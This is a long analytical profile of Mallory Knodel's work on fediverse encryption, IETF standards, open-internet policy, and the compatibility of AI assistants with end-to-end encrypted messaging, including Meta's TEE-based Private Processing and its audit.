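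The Sovereign Tech Agency is funding two separate teams to build the system, so that each can test whether its software works with the other's. One team makes Emissary, a platform for social apps, and the other makes Bonfire, a toolkit for community networks. By February 2026, Emissary's lead developer, Ben Pate, had key exchange, groups, messages, replies and notifications working, according to We Distribute's *Federated End-to-End Encrypted Messaging is Coming Soon*. Pate expected a general release around June.

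It is unclear whether Emissary met that date. Bonfire (2026) announced a new release on 30 August with a summary that covered the interface, feeds and bug fixes but not encrypted messages, although the post's underlying data already included some of the MLS vocabulary. Knodel is listed as a participant in the W3C's *SocialWebCG E2EE Task Force Call*, a monthly meeting on the specification that began a new series in June. On 5 December, Prodromou still described the community group as "working to standardise" the system.

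Even with a finished specification, most people would not get encrypted messaging straight away. In a forum thread about the We Distribute article *Federated End-to-End Encrypted Messaging is Coming Soon*, one commenter called the headline misleading because Emissary's encryption is for its own users, not for the fediverse. That is correct for now, since Mastodon users gain nothing until Mastodon and its apps support the extension.

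The foundation also expected a new version of ActivityPub itself in late 2026, but it does not appear to have come out by 5 December. Downes (2026) noted in October, in *Social Web Incubator Community Group*, that the W3C's community group tries out new technology and its Social Web Working Group turns it into formal standards. The encryption specification is still with the community group, so it could be left out of the new version of ActivityPub even if that version arrives soon.

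### The AT Protocol working group

Knodel also co-chairs the IETF group that is standardising the AT Protocol, which Bluesky developed. Each account on the protocol keeps its public posts in a repository signed with the account's key. Anyone can copy the repository and check the signature without trusting the computer that supplied the copy. An account can also move to a new host without breaking links to its old posts. This is difficult on ActivityPub because an account's identity there is a web address on a particular server.

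Developers took the idea to an IETF meeting in Montreal in November 2025. Knodel and Shuping Peng then "stepped forward" to chair the new group, according to the IETF's *personnel assignments for ATP*. The IETF's *Authenticated Transfer (atp)* dates their appointment to 17 March 2026 and the charter's approval to 19 March.

Under the charter, in the IETF's *Authenticated Transfer (atp)*, the group is to produce:

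- a standard format for repositories;
- a standard way to copy changes between computers quickly, including notices that a user has deleted something;
- a standard form of link, starting with "at:", that points to a particular record;
- requirements for the systems that identify accounts, with a public list of recommended ones;
- advice on running the protocol and testing whether different versions work together.

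Private data is outside the charter, so the group will not deal with encrypted messages. It also will not define what a "like" or a "follow" means. Its first milestone is to adopt a draft on the repository format.

The chairs run the meetings and help the participants reach consensus, according to AT Protocol's *Kicking off the ATP Working Group at the IETF* (2026). Knodel and Peng have some influence because they judge when there is consensus, but they cannot choose a design themselves or add private messages to the charter. Any major decision made at a meeting goes back to the mailing list for review.

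Knodel heads a foundation devoted to ActivityPub and co-chairs work on its main competitor, the AT Protocol. The AT Protocol team seemed content with this and thanked both chairs for getting involved. Sharing the job with Peng also makes it harder for Knodel to favour one side.

The charter probably matters more than who chairs the group. It requires participants to weigh any change against its effect on software already in use, and to keep supporting the two identity systems on the current network. This protects existing users, but it also favors Bluesky's original design choices. Knodel has long complained that dominant companies bring standards bodies technology that suits the companies themselves. Her group will face a mild form of the same problem, although Bluesky is much smaller than the companies she had in mind and its developers welcomed moving the protocol to an outside body.

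### Internet Exchange

Knodel founded the weekly newsletter Internet Exchange. It had been running for two years by October 2025, so it began while she was still at CDT. Its stated subject is "feminist perspectives on digital justice and tech". The issue of 7 May 2026 opened with a long essay by Knodel, followed by readings on the Zambian government's cancellation of RightsCon and links about the open social web. A paid subscription, normally $50 a year, includes more links and access to a private Signal group.

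Knodel first tried to fund the newsletter through philanthropy. By October 2025 she had turned Internet Exchange into a communications and technology collective that works for other organisations and keeps the newsletter going. Audrey Hingle is editor-in-chief, and two other colleagues handle publicity and technical work.

### Who threatens the open internet?

In July 2025 the newsletter published *Big Tech Redefined the Open Internet to Serve Its Own Interests*, an essay Knodel wrote with Burcu Kilic, a digital trade specialist at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They argue that large companies use the language of openness to resist regulation, and that these companies threaten the open internet more than trade barriers or state censorship do.

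Knodel and Kilic explained the history behind this to Hendrix. In the 1990s the Clinton administration decided to let industry lead on internet policy and to discourage other countries from regulating. At first, "openness" helped newcomers compete with the telephone companies. Skype, for example, let people avoid expensive long-distance calls. As the newcomers grew, the basic protocols stayed open, but most people came to depend on a few services that are hard to leave. The companies running them could still present a rule aimed at them as an attack on the internet.

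Kilic's best example is the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. She remembers people predicting that it would break the internet when it took effect in 2018, and it did not. She thinks the real problem was weak enforcement, and that large companies used the law to set themselves apart from smaller competitors. Because regulators barely enforce the law, however, the example is only weak evidence against similar warnings.

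Andrew Sullivan, then head of the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes the open internet, argued in Fortune (2023) that the main danger came from governments, including Western ones. Cambodia had proposed a "National Internet Gateway" that would send all of the country's traffic through one government facility. No social media company has that much control over a country's connection. The survey of censorship that Knodel helped to write also includes many examples of states blocking websites. The essay ranks Big Tech above state censorship as a threat, which may fit the United States and Europe but describes Cambodia or China poorly.

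Sullivan's European examples are more mixed. He warned that action by Ireland's data protection regulator could disconnect people from social media, a warning close to the kind Kilic distrusts. He also criticised draft laws in Brussels and London that would give governments and third parties access to private messages, and Knodel's work on encryption aligns her with him on that point.

European telecoms companies wanted large websites to pay them network fees for carrying traffic. Stanford CIS (2023), a centre at Stanford's law school, argued that the telecoms companies were exploiting anger at the big platforms to be paid twice for the same service. Knodel also calls such "fair share" proposals misguided. The case is awkward for the essay because it shows that hostility to Big Tech can be as useful to a powerful industry as talk of openness. Knodel's answer is to keep regulation of companies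 separate from regulation of the internet, which is sensible, but many real proposals, including this one, regulate both.

Knodel later made the argument more carefully in *From the Commons to Rentierism* (2026). She argues that some companies now profit mainly from owning bottlenecks, such as cloud services, undersea cables and the social connections that keep people on a platform. She admits that privacy reforms can make this worse. Encrypting DNS requests, for instance, hides them from the local internet provider but can send them to a few global companies instead.

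She also gives the defenders of openness more credit, writing that early internet culture's loyalty to openness held off this kind of control longer than regulation did. She criticises the EU for applying its rules on very large platforms to Wikipedia. Her main remedy is to require dominant platforms to use open protocols, because few have done so voluntarily and the alternatives her own foundation promotes, such as Mastodon, have struggled to displace them. This admission suggests that the foundation's technical work will not achieve much unless governments act too.

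### Roles in late 2026

Knodel was still executive director in September 2026, when she discussed decentralising the web with the security expert Bruce Schneier and Babette Ngene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). The EFF hosted the event (EFF, 2026), and the Social Web Foundation reported on it.

In August the IETF listed Knodel as chair of HRPC and the AT Protocol group. She also sat on the IRTF's steering group and a team that reviews IETF drafts. On her website, she offers advice to governments, charities and technology companies for $5,000 to $15,000 a month.

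## Arguments about AI, encryption and standards, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, three months after the Social Web Foundation launched, Knodel and eight co-authors published *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, a paper on whether AI assistants are compatible with encrypted messaging. She was studying cryptography at New York University, where most of her co-authors also worked. Knodel had the initial idea and planned the structure and recommendations with Sunoo Park, the faculty lead. Their co-authors wrote most of the technical and legal analysis (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025, revised version).

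They worried mainly that companies were building assistants into messaging apps and running short of human writing to train models on. Private messages are a large untapped supply.

Knodel and colleagues hold AI features to a strict standard of confidentiality, under which an outsider must not learn even the first letter of a message. A summary of a message and a model trained on that message therefore need as much protection as the message itself.

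### Summarising a group chat

Suppose Ana comes back from holiday to 200 unread messages in an encrypted group chat and asks an assistant to summarise them. Her phone has already decrypted the messages for her to read, and encryption no longer protects those decrypted copies. Whether they stay private therefore depends on where the assistant runs.

If the model runs on the phone, the messages stay there, and Knodel and colleagues consider the summary fully compatible with end-to-end encryption. But phones can only run small models. Apple's main on-device model had about three billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while large commercial assistants can have trillions.

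If the model runs on an ordinary server, the phone has to send the company a readable copy of all 200 messages. The company can then store them, study them or hand them to the police. This fails the test, even though nobody has broken the encryption. In theory, a technique called fully homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting a server compute on encrypted data and return an encrypted answer. But Zama, a company that works on the technique, estimated that running an average-sized language model this way costs about $5,000 per word, which would put a 100-word summary at about $500,000.

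The third option is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed-off area inside a server. Ana's phone encrypts the messages so that only the TEE can decrypt them. The model processes them there in plain text, and the hardware should stop everyone else, including the server's owner, from reading them. Before sending anything, the phone checks an "attestation", a signed statement of which software the TEE is running.

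Knodel and colleagues call a trusted execution environment (TEE) a substantial improvement on an ordinary server, but they don't accept it as end-to-end encryption. Its security relies on the design and manufacture of a chip, while encryption relies on mathematical problems that have withstood decades of scrutiny. Researchers keep finding ways to extract secrets from such chips.

Encrypted messaging already depends on hardware and on a company's honesty, as Knodel and colleagues acknowledge. WhatsApp's users, for example, trust Meta to write an app that doesn't secretly copy their messages. A TEE adds to this dependence, because Ana still has to trust the app and her phone, and now has to trust the server's chip as well.

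Apple's assistant used all three arrangements. It handled simple requests on the phone and sent harder ones to Apple's own TEEs. It also sent some requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT if the user had enabled it. Apple had not explained how the system chose among the three.

### Training, disclosure and consent

Knodel and colleagues are strictest about training AI models on users' messages. They compare a model that other people can query to a bundle of the messages used to train it. Models sometimes reproduce their training text word for word, so a stranger could extract a user's messages on purpose or receive them by accident.

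A company could use a private training method such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one entry in the training data can affect the result. A smaller value of epsilon (ε), the number that sets this limit, means more privacy. To match end-to-end encryption, ε would have to be zero, so that the model came out statistically the same with or without Ana's message. The same would have to hold for everyone else's messages, so there would be no reason to train on them.

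This argument is correct, but it doesn't show that a small ε would harm anyone. Someone who cares more about actual leaks than about the definition might accept a small risk in return for a better model. Under Knodel and colleagues' rules, a company offering that trade would have to stop calling the messages end-to-end encrypted.

Knodel and colleagues are more lenient with existing features. Signal's link previews and WhatsApp's unencrypted backups both break the strict definition, but they still count the two apps as end-to-end encrypted because such features are limited and users can turn them off. They admit that the boundary is vague. In their classification, an assistant that sends messages to a TEE would move WhatsApp down at least one category, to the same one as Zoom, which encrypts calls end to end only if the user turns that on. That seems harsh, since WhatsApp would still encrypt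 messages by default and share some of them when a user asks.

The paper's third recommendation is that a service should not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if a third party uses message content by default, and that a footnote is not enough. Zoom settled with the US Federal Trade Commission after claiming end-to-end encryption that not all its calls had. The paper also criticizes WhatsApp's wording. In November 2024, WhatsApp told people opening a chat with Meta AI that their "personal messages" stayed encrypted, but did not plainly say that their messages to Meta AI would not be.

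The fourth recommendation is that assistants stay off until the user turns them on. Apple did this at first, then turned its assistant on by default in a software update.

Consent is harder in group chats, because a member who asks AI for a summary also shares messages that others wrote. Knodel and colleagues tell companies to consider group consent, but don't say whether everyone has to agree or whether one member alone can refuse. This is a serious gap, since other people wrote most of the messages being summarised.

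Knodel and colleagues respond to the objection that Ana could paste Ben's messages into ChatGPT herself. They argue that pasting is one person's deliberate act, whereas a built-in assistant makes disclosure routine in an app whose maker promised not to read messages. This is a good answer when the assistant is on by default, but a weaker one when Ana has to enable a summary button and then press it, which is close to pasting.

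Summaries can also be wrong. If Eve, another member of the group, tricks the assistant into misreporting Ben's messages, Ana may fall out with Ben over something he never wrote. Unlike a disclosure, which nobody can undo, a false summary can be checked against the original messages.

In *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (Cryptography Engineering, 2025), the cryptographer Matthew Green called the paper "a good first stab" at important questions, though he did not agree with every conclusion.

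### What Meta built

Meta has since built the trusted execution environment (TEE) version of Ana's summary. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) announced a system for optional AI features, with a setting to keep sensitive chats out of them.

Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the process. Ana's phone first gets an anonymous credential to show that it is running the real WhatsApp. It then connects through another company's relay, which hides her internet address from Meta and makes it hard to steer her request to a machine that someone has tampered with. Fastly runs the relay, according to NCC Group (2025), a security firm that Meta hired to assess the summaries. The phone checks the TEE's attestation against a log kept by Cloudflare and sends the encrypted messages. The TEE returns a summary and loses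 access to the messages when the session ends.

Meta and Knodel agree on the main technical point. Meta wants the system to give the same level of privacy as end-to-end encryption, but describes the system as "backed by different technology which requires different security guarantees". It also acknowledges that AMD, which makes the processors, does not promise protection against some attacks that infer secrets indirectly, and that data may pass between the graphics chips unencrypted.

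Meta also hired auditors before launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them high-severity. In one, the system loaded some settings after taking the software fingerprint that phones check. A malicious insider could have used those settings to add code that recorded every message, and the attestation would still have looked valid. In another, an attacker who broke into a TEE once could have reused its attestation indefinitely on a fake server.

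Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems before launch, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed, giving its reasons. Trail of Bits blames the implementation rather than TEEs themselves, and thinks TEEs can support private AI features if companies implement the details correctly. But several of the flaws defeated the check used to establish whether a phone should trust the server, which supports Knodel and colleagues' decision to treat TEEs and encryption differently.

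In May 2026 Meta extended the system to one-to-one conversations with its assistant, according to ARY News' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026). These conversations contain no messages from other people, so they matter less to Knodel's argument than Side Chat does. Meta promised in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* that Side Chat would offer private help with any WhatsApp chat, using the context of the conversation. WhatsApp was testing it by July, according to TuttoAndroid's *WhatsApp introduce Side Chat* (2026).

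The technologist dkg argues in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* that TEEs give unreliable protection against an adversary as powerful as Meta, and that anyone who wants AI in a chat should run it locally. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, also find on-device AI less concerning. Their employer, the EFF, wants AI built into phones to have no access to encrypted conversations unless the user opts in.

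Many WhatsApp users were still confused about what Meta AI could read. In June 2026 a chain letter in German WhatsApp groups claimed that it would soon read all private chats unless administrators changed a setting by Saturday. ntv's *Nein, Meta-KI kann nicht auf Whatsapp-Gruppenchats zugreifen* (2026) dismissed the claim as nonsense, though the setting was real. In November, WhatsApp's chief executive, Kunal Shah, said that personal messages and calls would stay end-to-end encrypted as the company used more AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *WhatsApp To Use AI To Save Time, Privacy Unchanged* (2026). Knodel and colleagues had found the phrase "personal messages" ambiguous two years earlier, and it is still unclear whether it includes the copy of a message that a user sends to Meta AI for a summary.

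### Do AI companies have a reason to interoperate?

Private Processing accepts requests only from genuine WhatsApp apps. Knodel doubts that AI companies will choose to make their systems work together. In October 2025 she told Hendrix that "there is no incentive to interoperate when it comes to AI, none". She argued that a service has to use the internet's protocols to be part of the internet, but an AI company gains by keeping data its rivals lack. She therefore expected AI standards to appear where regulation required them, perhaps for specific uses such as government or health.

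Agent protocols are a counterexample. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI applications to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company's files. Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google announced support for MCP the following spring. In April 2025 Google launched Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different makers pass tasks to one another. Google gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation that June. No regulator had required either protocol, and both were available when Knodel gave the interview.

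Companies have an incentive to adopt a shared protocol because it reduces the number of connectors needed, and because staying out makes a company's own assistant less useful. Connecting ten assistants to 1,000 tools would otherwise take 10,000 connectors, one for each pair. If each assistant and each tool implements a shared protocol once, the total falls to 1,010 implementations.

Knodel's "none" is wrong about connections between agents but much closer to the truth about the models themselves. MCP can let an assistant consult Ana's calendar, but it doesn't give competitors the model's training data or let Ana move one assistant's information about her to another. Some companies publish their models' parameters, as Meta did with Llama, but this doesn't make one company's model work with another's. Her worry about who writes standards also still applies, because the first version of each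 protocol came from a single large AI company.

### Crawlers that don't state their purpose

In the same interview, Knodel complained about crawlers, the programs that copy web pages for search engines, AI training and other uses. A crawler sends a name, its "user agent", when it visits a site, and the site's owner can list unwelcome names in a file called robots.txt. Knodel said that until very recently a company used one name for all its crawlers, and she gave Meta as an example. An owner who blocked that name to keep pages out of AI training would also block the company's other crawlers, such as those that fetch previews of shared links.

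This was out of date by October 2025. OpenAI published separate names for training (GPTBot), search (OAI-SearchBot) and pages fetched at a user's request (ChatGPT-User). Meta had one name for link previews and another for AI training, Meta-ExternalAgent, which it also used for indexing content.

Her complaint fits Google better. Site owners could refuse some AI uses by listing Google-Extended in robots.txt, but no crawler visited under that name. Google's ordinary crawlers collected the pages, so an owner could not tell from a visit how Google would use them.

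The IETF set up the AI Preferences working group in early 2025 to address a related problem, how a site tells crawlers what they may do with its content. The group was supposed to agree on a vocabulary for uses such as AI training and on a way to attach preferences to web pages, but it had finished neither when Knodel spoke. Enforcement was outside its charter, so a company could read a preference and ignore it. Knodel expected finer controls to make only "a tiny dent" without regulation and shared norms, which seems right because compliance is voluntary.

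### The talk at the United Nations

In *Automating Justice, Designing Power*, Knodel recounts three points she made in a March 2026 talk at the UN Commission on the Status of Women, in a session on whether AI can improve women's and girls' access to justice.

She first argued that governance begins with design, long before regulation. Her example, from research she had done for US courts, was predictive policing, in which software analyses past crime data to guide police work. Such software may make policing easier but repeat the old injustices reflected in its data. She also mentioned having written guidance for courts on AI, but gave no title or details.

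Knodel also said that AI systems reproduce past patterns and don't generate fairer ones. This doesn't fit well with her call for designers to reduce bias, because if they can, their systems don't have to repeat whatever is in the data.

Her second point was that access to AI tools doesn't necessarily empower people. The tools can help people draft documents and understand complex material, which could be useful to a woman who can't afford a lawyer. But social media companies also promised to empower people, and they used people's data to sell advertising. Someone who asks a chatbot for help after an assault may reveal things she has told nobody else. Knodel wants such systems to collect as little data as possible and protect it well, and she cites her work on AI and encryption on this point.

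Her third point was that standards are also a form of governance. In her account, the internet's shared protocols produced a way of governing it in which many kinds of experts debate the rules. AI, she said, lacks comparable interoperability and therefore lacks this shared governance. She hoped that work on human rights in standards might help create both.

Interoperability and civil society participation are less closely linked than Knodel suggests. Telephone networks also interoperate, but governments have long had the leading role in the International Telecommunication Union, which sets many of their standards. Rights groups had to work for their place at the IETF, and they won't automatically get one where agent protocols are developed.

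Knodel had been more wary of standards bodies when she spoke to Hendrix five months earlier. She warned against treating political questions as technical ones, which she said suits authoritarian governments such as Russia's and China's. Her UN audience would have benefited from hearing that warning along with the encouragement to take part.

### AI agents on open social networks

The Social Web Foundation took up similar questions about its own field at a workshop in New Delhi in early 2026, which it organised with its funder, the Project Liberty Institute, and two other groups. A report followed in April. The institute's *AI, Agency, and Protocols* (2026) summarises it without naming individual authors, so the questions are best read as the organisers' shared concerns.

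They ask who controls an open social network once AI agents act for its users. Suppose Ana lets an agent read her fediverse messages and answer some of them. Her server needs a way to check that the agent is acting for her, what she has allowed it to do and whether she has withdrawn permission. If the protocol doesn't set rules for this, the agent's maker may set them for her. Once Ana withdraws permission, the server can refuse the agent's next request but can't recover messages the agent has already copied. Knodel and colleagues had noted the same problem with AI training, where opting out does not remove what a company has already used.

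The agent would also read what Ben wrote to Ana. Project Liberty Institute points out that this data comes from a relationship rather than one person, and asks what it would mean to govern it on that basis. This is a good question, but the encryption paper had already raised it in 2024, and an answer would be more useful now.

The organisers also worry that developers of agent protocols, including MCP, work largely apart from developers of social protocols and may duplicate decades of work. Knodel could help with this as co-chair of the IETF's AT Protocol group, but only for public posts.

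Last, they ask how to fund open networks without turning them into what they were meant to replace. They have not yet found a strong alternative to business models that exploit users' data. Knodel's foundation runs on grants, including one from Meta.
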